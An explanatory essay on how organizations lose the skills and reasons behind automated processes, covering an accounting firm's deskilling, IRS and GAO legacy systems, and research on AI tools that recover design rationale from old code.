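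AccComp organized workshops on example cases and sent the accountants to courses run by the chamber of commerce. This time attendance was compulsory. The accountants wrote manuals for difficult cases and for training new staff, and the vendor's consultants handled what the accountants could not. The researchers judged that the accountants' skills were clearly improving by mid-2017. Mary said she no longer had to keep checking the instructions. The firm also required accountants to try to solve problems among themselves before turning to the team leader.

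John called the period "really excruciating." Sue had spent most of her time on ordinary accounting but now spent most of it on fixed assets, and she did not like the change.

Still, AccComp was in a better position than the engineers who had to make Fogbank again. It had the old outputs and a manual, and it could buy the knowledge back from the vendor, whose experts still did this work every day. If the vendor had closed, AccComp would have had to work out the allocations from the law and its old files.

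### How relying on the software led to lost skill

In 2023 Rinta-Kahila and colleagues represented the case as a set of feedback loops. They adapted a pattern that management writers call "shifting the burden," in which people relieve a symptom with a quick fix that gradually weakens the lasting solution, as when a tired person drinks more coffee instead of sleeping better.

At AccComp the symptom was the burden of fixed-asset work. The lasting remedy was to do the work attentively, which meant understanding each step, keeping up with the law and checking the results. This takes effort at first, but the work becomes easier as people get better at it. Automation relieved the burden at once. It also set off the following chain:

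| Link in the model | What happened at AccComp |
|---|---|
| More reliance leads to more complacency | FAMSyst made no visible mistakes, and the accountants stopped worrying about the work |
| More complacency leads to less attention | They ignored the explanations and filed reports without checking them |
| Less attention leads to less skill | They forgot procedures or never learned them |
| Less skill leads to a heavier burden | Without FAMSyst, they struggled with work the firm had once done by hand |
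| A heavier burden leads to more reliance | They pleaded for automatic functions in the new system |

The last step leads back to the first, so the process reinforces itself. The firm's managers were part of a second loop. Relying on FAMSyst freed the accountants for other tasks and improved the firm's performance. Managers saw this benefit and no harm, so they had little reason to enforce training, and the accountants paid even less attention. In some professions, outside pressure can interrupt this loop. The researchers cite hospitals, which society expects to keep their staff competent regardless of short-term savings.

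The fourth link in the table has no visible effect while the software is working, which makes the deskilling latent. The accountants found work on fixed assets easy throughout those years, although it would have been harder for them each year without FAMSyst.

Some of FAMSyst's best qualities made the forgetting worse. A less reliable program would have forced the accountants to check its results, and so to remember how. In the model, the explanation features help people who read the explanations understand the work, but they also make others comfortable not understanding it, because the explanation will be there if they ever need it.

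People can rely on a program for every calculation and still examine closely what it does, so the researchers think managers should concentrate on attention. They also suggest treating inattention as a warning sign, because it is easier to find out whether employees check results than to measure their skill.

The model plausibly explains one case, but the researchers built it from that same case. They then showed it to four people at two other accounting companies, who found it clear and recognized the problem. This shows that the model makes sense to accountants, but nobody has measured how strong its links are. The model contains no rates or quantities, and the researchers say they cannot tell exactly when the skills disappeared.

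### Process knowledge loss

Other researchers have looked for the same problem in robotic process automation (RPA), in which software "bots" do routine office tasks by using existing programs much as a person would, such as copying figures from one screen to another. American Accounting Association material on the risks of RPA lists five main challenges, including that employees who rely on bots may forget how to do the tasks themselves. Researchers call this process knowledge loss. The term describes what the organization as a whole no longer knows, while deskilling usually refers to individuals.

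For *Is RPA Causing Process Knowledge Loss?*, Mirispelakotuwa, Syed and Wynn reviewed 51 publications and interviewed seven people who build or manage bots. One interviewee thought that employees who stop doing and discussing a process tend to forget it within six months to a year. Another had gone back to a business team with questions and learned that nobody there had done the task for two years.

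Knowledge can also go out of date without anyone forgetting anything. One interviewee described an identity check that had required only a driving license number until a new security rule required the card number as well. When a developer adds a step like this to the bot, the employees who used to do the check may never hear about it, so they remember an old version of the process.

The interviewees disagreed about whether documents prevent the loss of knowledge. A project lead at an insurance company believed the knowledge would survive the experts' departure because the team had written it down. A project manager in the same industry also valued documents but thought they could not match hands-on experience, and a consultant in local government said their team had not captured everything. The interviewees mostly see the work from the technical side, and nobody tested their opinions by asking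 employees to do a task without the bot.

*Is RPA-Related Process Knowledge Loss Real?* (Mirispelakotuwa, Syed and Wynn, 2024) studied a clothing manufacturer and distinguished three kinds of process knowledge. Mirispelakotuwa's *Unveiling Dynamics Between Robotic Process Automation and Process Knowledge Loss* defines them as knowing the sequence of activities, knowing how outside circumstances affect the process, and having practical experience of it. A bot's instructions preserve the sequence quite well, but the rationale for a process mostly involves outside circumstances, such as a change in the law, which the instructions need not mention. Mirispelakotuwa says research on the subject is still at an early stage.

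#### The bots at KAS Bank

Oshri and Plugge (2021), in *What Do You See in Your Bot?*, interviewed 15 people at KAS Bank in the Netherlands, which had automated 20 financial processes with five bots. Most employees had never understood a whole process, although later papers cite the bank as a place where automation made them lose that understanding. Before the bots, they concentrated on entering data and solving problems in their own steps. The team setting up the bots had trouble describing any process from beginning to end because each employee could explain only a part of it.

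At KAS Bank, then, automation mainly exposed ignorance that already existed. It may also have reduced that ignorance, because the team had to map each process before programming a bot, and the bank displayed the resulting charts in its offices.

The bots also failed much more often than FAMSyst. In a trial, 20 percent of transactions became exceptions that a person had to fix. The bank wanted a bot to handle 2,000 transactions a week, so that rate would leave about 400 for its staff. Some employees investigated the causes and helped to redesign the process. Others found it discouraging to correct single errors while seeing little of the surrounding data, and they looked for other jobs. Frequent failures keep people involved without necessarily teaching them how the process works.

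### Studies that found no deskilling

Earlier research on automation and skill is divided, as Rinta-Kahila and colleagues acknowledged in 2018. Several studies of auditors found that long-term use of software that helps them make decisions reduced their knowledge or skill. But one study of enterprise systems, which combine many of a company's functions in one program, found no deskilling. Research on government offices found that greater use of information technology went along with higher demands on employees' technical and even social skills. Another study found that people knew less about the task but more about the system, and that their performance came to depend mainly on knowing the system.

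The researchers suggest that some studies may have missed the deskilling because it was latent. That could well be true, but the same argument could dismiss any study that failed to find a loss. Settling the question requires taking the software away and testing how well people work without it. HRD's *Skill decay* reports one such result, which the 2026 International AI Safety Report cites. Within three months of receiving AI support, clinicians became 6 percent worse at detecting tumors unaided. This evidence is far more direct than any about AccComp, but it concerns a different kind of work and doesn't show whether the clinicians could still explain their decisions.

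The study that found a trade-off may help to reconcile the others. An employee who understands the system can perform well for years with little knowledge of the task, and a researcher who measures performance then will find no harm. A study of AccComp's accountants in 2014 would have found that they performed well.

The type of automation probably matters too. A program that leaves some steps or decisions to people gives them regular practice, whereas FAMSyst did nearly everything. But the studies of auditors suggest that people can lose knowledge even when the software only advises them.

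### Keeping people in practice

AccComp's precautions before 2015 all depended on accountants taking an interest in something they had no immediate use for. Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*, asked two of the researchers, Esko Penttinen and Joona Ruissalo, what might work better. They suggested regular workshops on unusual cases, training without the automation, and periodic audits in which employees must justify the software's results. The software could also prompt employees for a justification from time to time.

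All of these require people to use what they know instead of just giving them access to an explanation. Carol's question about where the numbers came from was a small audit of this kind, but she asked it after FAMSyst had gone. If someone had asked it every year from 2008, the firm would have found the problem while it still had the software and the key user. These are only proposals, though. The 2023 paper left methods of preventing skill loss to future research, and Penttinen told Athow that the team was still writing a paper on them.

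KAS Bank appointed "process champions," who taught colleagues how the automated processes worked and encouraged them to suggest improvements. Every two months, they reviewed what the bots had done and looked for the causes of failures. Managers told Oshri and Plugge that this improved the bots, but nobody measured whether it improved the employees' understanding.

Other organizations have people do the automated work by hand. Pilots periodically fly without the autopilot because they have to take over if it fails, and navigators can practice without satellite positioning for the same reason. The 2023 paper cites research linking air crashes to pilots' loss of skill, and reports of people getting lost when GPS was unavailable. This evidence supports the view that people lose skills when automation does the work, but it does not show how much practice they need or how well practice works. Toyota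 has returned some automated work to manual lines so that its workers keep learning how to do it and improve it. The evidence for the benefits is Toyota's own account, which is weaker than a comparison between similar lines with and without manual work would be.

Practicing a task manually preserves the ability to do it more reliably than it preserves the reasons for it, as Fogbank showed. Practice is more likely to preserve the reasons in fixed-asset accounting, because an accountant who works manually has to interpret the law and deal with the difference between the accounts and the tax return. But accountants who practice only on easy cases will learn little about difficult ones, which is a good argument for the workshops on unusual cases.

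Staying in practice need not take much work. AccComp could have had its accountants calculate depreciation by hand for two or three clients each year and compare their results with FAMSyst's. Any difference would have revealed either a fault in the software or a gap in the accountants' knowledge. If the accountants had taken turns, the firm would have depended less on one key user.

An organization cannot do this for every task, and Penttinen admits that it is hard to decide which skills are worth keeping. He suggests that companies consider how likely they are to lose a tool, or to need an old skill again because the law or their own strategy has changed. AccComp's managers could have answered part of this question in 2015, since they were planning to remove the tool.

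### The case for automating anyway

John, identified in the 2018 paper as the accounting manager, still wanted automation after 2015, though he had more reason than most to distrust it. He says that profit margins in outsourced accounting are so thin that "automation is the way to go," and that handling fixed assets manually takes too much time. He was deeply frustrated that the firm had dropped FAMSyst without an equivalent replacement. But he saw some good in the "return to the roots," because his staff would now be more likely to notice a wrong number, and he said he could never undervalue know-how.

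His accountants agreed with him about the software. They wanted automation to take over a task they disliked, whereas workers often fear it will take their jobs. The researchers called this "reverse luddism" and wondered how much the recovered skills were worth if the profession was going to automate the work anyway.

The record supports John on the main point. For seven years or more, FAMSyst produced better tax reports than the firm had produced by hand, and the damage came only after AccComp removed it. If AccComp had kept it, the accountants' loss of skill might never have done any harm. But the accountants did not control that decision, and the vendor could have raised its prices or stopped selling the product. The 2023 paper warns that a firm in this position loses bargaining power as its staff forget the work.

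John's argument justifies leaving the calculations to software, but not every accountant has to stop understanding them. A firm could keep most of the time savings and still have a few people who can work through a difficult case and recognize when somebody proposes to cut an essential function. AccComp had at least one such person in 2015, the key user, who was unhappy with the decision but evidently could not change it. The firm needed someone with the power to hold up the change, as a nuclear plant's design authority can.

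## Old government computer systems in the United States

AccComp lost track of what one program did, and the vendor still employed people who could explain it. Many American federal agencies depend on programs whose original authors must have retired long ago. For GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), auditors asked 24 major agencies to name the three old systems they most needed to modernize. They scored the 69 systems that the agencies named on 16 attributes, including age, operating cost and security risk, and singled out the 11 with the worst scores:

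| Department or agency | Age in years | Outdated language | Modernization plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60 | Yes | None |
| Treasury (first system) | 59 | Yes | Partial |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Partial |
| Treasury (second system) | 51 | Yes | Partial |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | Complete |
| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | Partial |
| Transportation | 31 | Yes | Partial |
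| Commerce | 30 | No | Partial |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | Complete |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | None |
| Interior | 23 | Yes | Complete |

A complete plan had to include milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what to do with the old system. Three systems had a complete plan, six had a partial one and two had none. The Department of Defense had reportedly started modernizing its 60-year-old system without a plan. GAO drew up a similar list of ten systems in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernizing only three of them. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology (IT). About 80 percent of that goes to operating and maintaining existing systems, according to GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025).

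An old system doesn't necessarily use an outdated programming language. The Environmental Protection Agency's system is 51 years old and uses none, though manufacturers no longer support some of its hardware. The Interior Department's system is less than half that age and uses an outdated language. An agency could meet all three of GAO's criteria for a plan without anyone there knowing why the old system's rules exist.

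### How tax law builds up in a program

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, keeps the official record of each person's tax account in the Individual Master File. Virtually all the agency's other systems depend directly or indirectly on the file's output, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). GAO did not name the 11 systems, and the master file may not be one of them. National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* suggests that the master file could be another Treasury system, which was on GAO's 2019 list.

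The IRS started using computers to keep track of taxpayers in the early 1960s. *Modernizing tax processing systems* (Sieger, 2022), written while Sieger was the agency's chief information officer, describes how planes brought tapes from around the country to a computing center in West Virginia once a week. The IRS has since moved the work to modern mainframes, but many of its programs are still in assembly language, in which a programmer writes individual instructions for a particular type of machine.

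Congress changes tax law often, and the IRS has to turn each change into instructions a computer can follow. For example, a law passed in July 2025 lets workers deduct some of their overtime pay from their taxable income. The deduction covers only the part above the worker's regular rate, so someone who normally earns $20 an hour and gets $30 for an hour of overtime can deduct $10. IRS staff must decide which form will include this figure and what to do if it is missing or looks wrong. Programmers then have to fit the new instructions around the old ones, which must keep working because people still file and correct returns for earlier years.

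By 2022, according to Sieger, the code that the IRS was converting included 40 years of such changes. It had more than 6,000 logical paths, or routes that a case could take through the program. The IRS used some of them only once every ten years.

The IRS has one big advantage over Howard's imaginary payroll office, because anyone can look up the published statute behind a tax credit. But the statute doesn't show how IRS staff in 1987 interpreted an ambiguous phrase, or why they resolved a conflict between two provisions in a particular way. Michelson thought such interpretations were the hardest thing to recover at nuclear plants, where the regulations were also still in print.

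Laws, regulations and manuals each contain some of the rules, but only the IRS's program combines them in enough detail to produce a balance for a particular taxpayer. In that sense the code becomes the only working statement of the rules. The IRS treated it that way when it wrote a replacement, judging the new program by whether its output matched the old one's.

### Replacing the master file

The IRS abandoned its first replacement for the master file, the Customer Account Data Engine, in 2009 and started again with CADE 2. By September 2024 it had spent $2 billion on modernizing the master file. GAO found that the agency had changed its plans several times and that one major milestone had slipped from 2014 to 2023. In January 2023, GAO reported that the IRS had also suspended two projects essential to the replacement.

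The hardest part of the work involved two programs that post transactions to taxpayers' accounts and settle them. In 2016 the IRS set up a project to rewrite both in Java. Sieger reported in July 2022 that the IRS had converted more than 90 percent of the core code for processing individual returns and hoped to finish in fiscal year 2023.

To show that the new engine worked, the project then ran the old and new programs and compared their output. Staff sorted the defects they found into three groups, according to *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. Some were coding errors in the new Java programs. Others were problems with the logic or data of the master file itself. The rest were "acceptable differences," which the IRS would leave alone after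 testing that they did not harm other systems.

Unlike the payroll tests Howard describes, this comparison allowed the IRS team to conclude that the old system was wrong. But when the two programs disagree, somebody has to know what the law requires in that case, and often why the master file handled it as it did, to decide which is right.

A comparison on live data also covers only the cases that come up during the test. The IRS planned to run the two systems side by side for eight months of 2024. A code path used once in ten years would have about a one in fifteen chance of running in that time. Testers can invent a case for such a path, but they then need to know the correct result. The eight months also missed the peak of the filing season, when the new engine would be under the most strain.

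The IRS had planned to start this parallel run only after the new engine had completed 38 processing cycles without a defect. By September 2023 the team knew it would miss that target. In November the chief information officer agreed to start on time anyway, test the key cycles and fix as many defects as possible along the way. The project's managers told TIGTA that this approval was verbal, although a briefing document from the same day listed the risks. In December staff marked the scheduling risk as closed, so it disappeared from the quarterly reports used to inform Congress. TIGTA concluded that staff should have left the risk open because the team was still fixing defects.

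The IRS put off the switch until after the 2025 filing season, at a cost of up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). John Koskinen, a former commissioner, said in Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024) that modernizing without changing the master file "turns out to be very difficult."

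In March 2025 the IRS told GAO that it had paused its modernization programs, including the one for the master file, while it reconsidered its priorities. By June it had drafted nine initiatives to replace the previous 23 programs. The new engine still went into use, and the Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* reports that two critical runs have used it consistently since mid-2025. The IRS has also converted several of the runs that prepare transactions for posting but still has to translate others from assembly language. In a privacy assessment approved in May 2026, the IRS (2026) still described the Individual Master File as a core tax processing system.

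### The staff cuts of 2025

In 2022 Sieger wrote that the IRS had only a "small cadre of experts" in assembly language. These experts had to keep the old system up to date with the law while helping to replace it. The Treasury Department's plan describes new staff as increasingly unfamiliar with the old languages and data structures. The employees who know them are eligible to retire.

The IRS then lost a large part of its technology staff within a year. By June 2025, about 2,000 technology employees and the agency's technology leaders had left, and it had fired more than 50 IT executives (Government Executive, 2025). TIGTA found that 2,497 IT employees left in the year to January 2026 and that the IRS reassigned another 1,143 to other work against their will, according to FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump*.

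GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026) found that the IRS's staff reductions "were not targeted or strategic." The IRS refused nobody who applied to the first resignation program and only nine filing-season employees who applied to the second. It seems to have made little effort to identify employees who knew things nobody else did. It later withdrew some resignation agreements to get people back, but a GAO official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *GAO Finds IRS Could Improve Staffing, ERC Administration* said the senior IT staff who left were hard to replace and junior staff had to take over their tasks.

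Meanwhile, the IRS had to put the new tax law into its systems in time for the 2026 filing season. TIGTA's *Final Results of the 2025 Filing Season* (2025) had warned that the agency would have fewer IT resources to do this. One system for paper returns was not ready to process individuals' 2025 returns for the first six weeks of the year, and another could not scan businesses' 2025 returns at any point in the season. IRS officials told GAO that experienced IT acquisition staff had left, which delayed the paperwork for buying the necessary programming updates. The clearest documented harm therefore came from losing people who knew how to buy technology, and having more assembly programmers would not have prevented it.

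Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, told senators that the filing season was the most successful in history and that the staff cuts had done no harm. Senate Democrats disputed this. Most people file electronically, so the season could have gone well for them despite the trouble with paper returns. But a good season is weak evidence that the IRS still understands the master file. AccComp's reports also looked fine for months after the firm had lost the ability to produce them correctly. The IRS may not discover what its former experts knew until it has to change something only they understood.

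The agency has since been hiring. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reported in October that the agency had hired more than 4,000 people during the year, although its total headcount had barely changed. New employees can learn assembly language from a course, but they will need a colleague or a document to learn the history of a particular rule.

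### Did COBOL cause the unemployment crisis of 2020?

Many people first heard about old government code in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses across the country. In one week Americans filed more than six million new claims for unemployment benefits, compared with a little over 200,000 in a normal week. State websites crashed, and many people waited weeks for money. In April Phil Murphy, the governor of New Jersey, publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL. Many people soon came to believe that the benefit systems had failed because hardly anyone could still program them.

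The historian Mar Hicks disputed this later that year in *Built to Last*, an essay in the magazine *Logic*. In New Jersey, Hicks wrote, the COBOL programs that processed the claims had kept working, but the website where people submitted them had failed. The website was written in Java, the language to which the IRS was converting its own code. Hicks blamed governments for cutting back on the people who maintain such systems.

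Florida had replaced its old unemployment system in 2013, but the new one broke down in 2020 too, which also contradicts the popular explanation. A website built for ordinary demand is likely to fail when claims rise about thirtyfold within weeks, whatever programming language it uses. States had little spare money to prepare because federal funding for administering the benefits depends largely on the number of claims, and it had shrunk during the years of low unemployment before the pandemic.

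But old software did restrict what the government could do. Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits, instead of replacing a set share of each person's wages, partly because officials doubted that many states could reprogram their systems in time to calculate individual amounts. That difficulty could have come from a lack of programmers, tangled code or uncertainty about what a change might break, and the decision to pay a flat amount doesn't show which mattered most.

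#### A shortage of programmers and a loss of reasons

An agency that cannot find COBOL programmers can train some, hire contractors or convert the code to a newer language. None of these steps will recover the lost reasons for the program's rules, because a fluent COBOL programmer can work out how a state's program treats a claim without learning why it does so.

The IRS's conversion to Java mainly addresses the shortage of programmers. Sieger expected that any trained developer could update the new programs. The Treasury Department makes a similar claim but adds the qualification "assuming training in tax administration." That is a large assumption, because the new code will contain the same thousands of paths, and a developer who knows Java but not tax law will be no better able to judge whether one of them is still needed. The conversion could even make the reasons for these paths harder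 to find if old comments and familiar names disappear.

Auditors have mostly described the IRS's problem as a shortage of skills. In 2018 GAO warned about the agency's reliance on old languages, its outdated hardware and its lack of staff with critical skills. These warnings do not establish that the IRS has forgotten why its tax rules exist, and for many rules the statute gives at least part of the reason. Some indirect evidence suggests that the agency lacks a full description of its rules outside the code. The Treasury Department's plan includes "logic harvesting" for one function and continued extraction of logic from the old runs, which staff would have less need to do if they had a complete and current specification. AI tools can speed up this work, and the IRS has already used some to improve its converted Java code.

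### A decision GAO could not explain

The IRS also had trouble finding out the reasons for decisions that were only months old. It sent layoff notices to three units in April 2025 and withdrew them in August. The letters canceling the layoffs gave no explanation. IRS personnel officials told GAO that the Treasury Department had made the decisions without telling the agency why.

GAO had a similar problem with a modernization plan that it dropped without recording why. According to GAO OIG's *Information Technology Modernization* (2026), the inspector general's report on the episode, the plan was dated September 28, 2021, and contained 61 initiatives to carry out over five years for about $29 million. Many would help GAO move its software to the cloud, meaning computers it could use over the internet.

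An acting chief information officer took over in February 2023 and a permanent one in May. Both confirmed that GAO was no longer actively using its five-year plan when they arrived. But in July, GAO told the public in its annual performance plan that the five-year plan "will result in improvements in IT efficiency." Anyone reconstructing the history from published documents would have concluded that the five-year plan was still in force.

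The inspector general's staff began their audit in May 2025, a little over two years after GAO had set the plan aside. Although they interviewed the former chief administrative officer and current officials, the only reason their report gives for setting the plan aside is that GAO's modernization work had evolved. Current officials suggested that their predecessors might not have thought there was a decision to document.

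The initiatives' progress makes this suggestion believable. By May 2026 GAO had completed 39 of the 61, and another 14 were under way. It had paused six, canceled one and replaced one. The managers may have kept working on individual projects and gradually stopped consulting the plan, without ever formally deciding to abandon it.

The damage appears modest, since most of the work went ahead. But GAO could not easily tell the inspector general how much the initiatives had cost, because it had recorded some of the smaller ones under larger projects. A future manager considering whether to fund another five-year plan can't learn whether the last one was too rigid, too expensive or just overtaken by events.

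Federal standards, which GAO publishes, require agencies to document significant events. GAO officials told the inspector general that they had no specific step for recording major changes and relied on their overall process of developing plans and documents. They have since agreed to strengthen their controls. But a requirement to record significant decisions would have done little good in 2022 or 2023 unless someone had recognized that letting the plan lapse was a significant decision.

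## Recovering lost reasons from old code with AI

With AI, organizations may not need to recognize an important decision when it happens. If a model can read an organization's whole codebase along with its change history, tickets and emails, staff can ask it later why the decision was made.

Waiting to reconstruct reasons until someone needs them has several advantages. Recording reasons takes time, and nobody will ever question most of the decisions. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which the obstacles to recording reasons included a lack of time, budget and suitable tools. Nuclear engineers recovered some reasons from old letters and minutes, and a model could read far more of these papers than they could. A message written during an argument about a change may also be more candid than a justification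 written for the file.

### From source code to a list of rules

Tools for reading old code often begin with conventional analysis software, which gives the same result every time. It splits each program into its grammatical parts, then traces which programs call each other and where each piece of data goes. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (Kalohia, 2026) describes a system that adds a language model to this method. The model uses the analysis to write requirements that people outside the programming team can read, and each requirement is linked to the code.

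*AgentModernize* (2026) describes a tool that uses a model to extract both explicit rules, which appear in a condition or a comment, and implicit rules, which the model infers from things like default values and error handling. For each rule, the tool records a plain-language description, the file and line numbers, the inputs and effects, and a confidence score of high, medium or low. A model can also help write regression tests for the replacement program.

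Finally, the model drafts explanations for the people who will maintain the system. COBOL programs were often too long for a model to process at once, so the tool in *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025) uses several AI agents together, which start by explaining single functions. Models have also been trained on little COBOL, because companies keep much of it confidential. *CoSTAR* (2026) puts COBOL's share of programming-language text at 0.0186 percent. The public code lacks human-written summaries that a model could have learned from.

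### Results from real projects

Most of the published figures come from people with a stake in the projects. According to an IBM-sponsored article in GovTech, a team at California's Department of Motor Vehicles used IBM's tools to analyze nearly 5 million lines of COBOL and assembly code within a year. Experts had estimated that extracting, converting and validating the department's business rules by hand would take up to five years, and the tools reportedly cut this to 15 months. The accuracy of the COBOL output rose from roughly 30 percent to 80 percent as the team improved the system. The time saved is measured against an estimate because nobody did the work by hand, and 80 percent accuracy still leaves a lot for people to correct. Kalohia reports a similar gain, with analysis running 3.2 to 3.3 times faster on 3.4 million lines of a company's own code.

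There are fewer accounts from the agencies themselves. The chief technology officer of an Air Force software team describes using several language models to turn old code, some of it COBOL, into a working Java application (Stanley, in *Air Force Business and Enterprise Systems Directorate Advances Code Modernization with AI*). Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI's Help* (2025) reports that the Social Security Administration also planned to use AI to upgrade its COBOL. In the same article, a consultant named Mudrovcic, whose team used AI on a European government agency's pension system, compares the tools to a "very wise old colleague who knows everything."

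Comparing a model to an old colleague overstates what the model can recover. The colleague may remember the meeting at which someone chose a rule, but the model has only what people wrote down. The contractor CGI describes a federal agency that suddenly took over a financial system from the outside organization that had built it. About 20 percent of the source code was redacted, and there were almost no comments or documentation. A model can still describe much of what such a system does, but it has very little written history to work from.

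These figures all concern speed or the extraction of rules, not how often a model recovers the right reason for a rule, so evidence on that has to come from experiments.

### How many reasons are in the records?

Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran the best test so far in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*. They chose 63 changes to five widely used open-source Java projects and collected the messages, bug reports, discussions, reviews and code comments connected with each. Two people then read 2,602 sentences and marked those that gave part of the reason for a change.

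For 61 of the 63 changes, somebody had written down the goal, meaning what the change was supposed to do. Only 34 had a stated need, meaning why anyone wanted the change. Rejected alternatives appeared for 9, and constraints for none. Only 3 of the 68 sets of code comments contained any rationale.

This weakens the case for waiting, because these were active projects whose developers discuss their work in public. The researchers also left out very large changes and changes with several purposes, which should have made the reasons easier to find. Some of the missing needs may have been in chats or mailing lists, which the team did not search, and others may have been too obvious to mention. But an agency with forty-year-old COBOL will seldom have records this good.

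When a reason existed, AI was good at finding it. The team built a tool called Argus, which collects the documents for a change, picks out the sentences that give reasons and summarizes them. They developed it on 13 of the changes and tested it on the other 50. In the results below, precision is the share of the sentences Argus picked that the human readers also marked, and recall is the share of the sentences the readers marked that Argus found.

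| Part of the rationale | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 76.6% | 95.5% |
| Need | 39.2% | 91.1% |
| Rejected alternatives | 15.4% | 80.0% |
| All three | 51.4% | 93.2% |

So Argus missed very little, but about half of what it picked was wrong. It often mislabeled the description of a problem as the motive for the change. In one case, a bug report described debug mode failing to log certain events, but the change only removed an unnecessary package. Argus also mislabeled background information and error logs as motives. It listed one workaround as a rejected alternative, although a later comment showed that the application already used it.

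These mistakes carried over into the summaries. The researchers evaluated the stated need for 33 changes. For 9 of them, Argus gave a need although the readers had found none in the records. About half of the 50 test changes had no documented need, so Argus made one up for more than a third of that half.

Argus ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025. With the same instructions, the newer GPT-5.2 had the same recall but a precision of only 42.3 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash had a precision of 29.4 percent. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may read too much into a sentence. But GPT-5.2 reached 52.4 percent after the team rewrote the instructions for it, so the prompt probably accounts for much of the difference. All three models are older than the best models of late 2026, which may well misread fewer documents but still could not find the 29 needs that were missing from those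 documents.

Twelve Java programmers also tried the summaries, and in 29 of their 35 ratings they agreed that a summary helped them understand a change. But they saw only the summary, the commit message (the note a programmer attaches to a change) and the changed code, so they often could not tell whether the stated need was true. Three asked for links to the original documents, which Argus could provide because it records the source of each sentence.

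#### Reasons in the Linux kernel

Linux developers explain their changes unusually carefully, and the project's guidelines tell them to give their reasons in the commit message. *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2025) uses 404 of these messages about the part of the kernel that shuts down programs when memory runs out. People had already labeled all 2,234 sentences in the messages. A small neural network trained on these labels identified sentences that contained a reason, with about 92 percent precision and 90 percent recall.

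Separating the reason from the decision was harder. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, now a very old model, 774 sentences that contained both, and for 247 of them it failed to return one or the other. Even this result depended on the prompt. When they allowed the model to answer "None," it did so for 23 of 25 trial sentences. It almost stopped answering "None" after they told it that every sentence contained a decision and a reason. That instruction was fair because people had already checked the sentences, but giving it for unchecked code would push the model to invent reasons.

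The team also searched for decisions that contradicted each other and found 396 pairs. Some of these pairs were ordinary maintenance of the same code, in which one developer had added a function and another had later replaced it. Dhaouadi and colleagues had deliberately left timing out of their analysis, so it couldn't distinguish a disagreement from a change of mind.

The Linux results on how well AI can recover reasons are encouraging, but they come from a project that asks people to record those reasons, so they don't suggest that recording is unnecessary.

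### A good reason may not be the real one

Zhou and colleagues tested how well AI models could supply the reasons themselves. They collected 100 decisions about software architecture from the programming forum Stack Overflow and the code-sharing site GitHub. Each came with a problem, the chosen solution and an explanation of the choice. The researchers gave only the problem and the solution to five models, all now long out of date: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The discussions were all more recent than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorized the explanations.

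Depending on how the researchers prompted them, the models reproduced on average 63 to 72 percent of the arguments the human experts had given. But they also produced many more arguments than the experts, and only 24 to 28 percent of the models' arguments matched the experts'. The researchers judged another 64 to 69 percent correct and helpful, and only 2 to 3 percent misleading. One misleading argument, for example, was that running parts of a program as separate processes would use resources more efficiently, which left out the overhead of passing data between them.

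The models came up with sensible points that the experts had left out. This is a good result for someone choosing a design but a much worse one for someone reconstructing history, because an argument that nobody considered at the time, however helpful, is a false account of the reasons for the decision. The experts may have thought of some of the extra arguments without including them in their posts, but neither the models nor the researchers could identify which ones.

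Newer models have the same weakness. In *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović et al., 2026), three models described the intent, requirements and architecture of software projects, and a fourth model graded the descriptions for 1,000 of those projects. On a scale of 1 to 5, the descriptions averaged about 4 for clarity but only 2.1 to 3.0 for correctness. Some errors probably arose because the models were given only a map of each project and a few supporting files, not the full source code.

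The team then asked an AI agent to rebuild 29 software libraries from these documents. When the agent received the recovered requirements and architecture as well as the statement of intent, the new libraries' structure was more like the original, but the additions did not significantly change how many hidden tests the libraries passed. The documents evidently captured some of how the software was organized. Sas and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the original stakeholders' intent from code, so they graded the statements of intent only on whether the code supported them.

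### Why identical code can have different histories

Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, but however capable they are, they can't always recover the reason from the code alone. Different histories can produce identical code, as with the payroll exception and the unprotected variable on Ariane 5.

Elementary probability makes the point exactly. Let A and B be two possible reasons for a rule. After someone reads the code, the odds between them are

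P(A | code) / P(B | code) = [P(code | A) / P(code | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last fraction is the odds before reading the code. If both reasons would have led a programmer to write the same code, the middle fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. A model that picks A is then relying entirely on its general estimate of which reason is more common. That may be a decent guess, but it would be the same for every organization with that code.

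Code often contains clues about why it was written. A variable called `UNION_MAX` or a date that matches a change in the law would make one explanation more likely than another. A model that has read a lot of law and code may spot a clue that a person would miss. When the code has no more clues, only evidence from outside it can help.

Suppose a benefits program holds every payment above $10,000 for a day, and nobody knows why. The table lists some possible reasons and the evidence that could confirm each one.

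| Possible reason | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| A law required the delay | A statute or regulation with the same threshold, in force when the programmers added the rule, and a document connecting the two |
| The bank required it | The contract that applied at the time |
| An old fraud check ran overnight | A dated ticket asking for the delay so that the check could finish |
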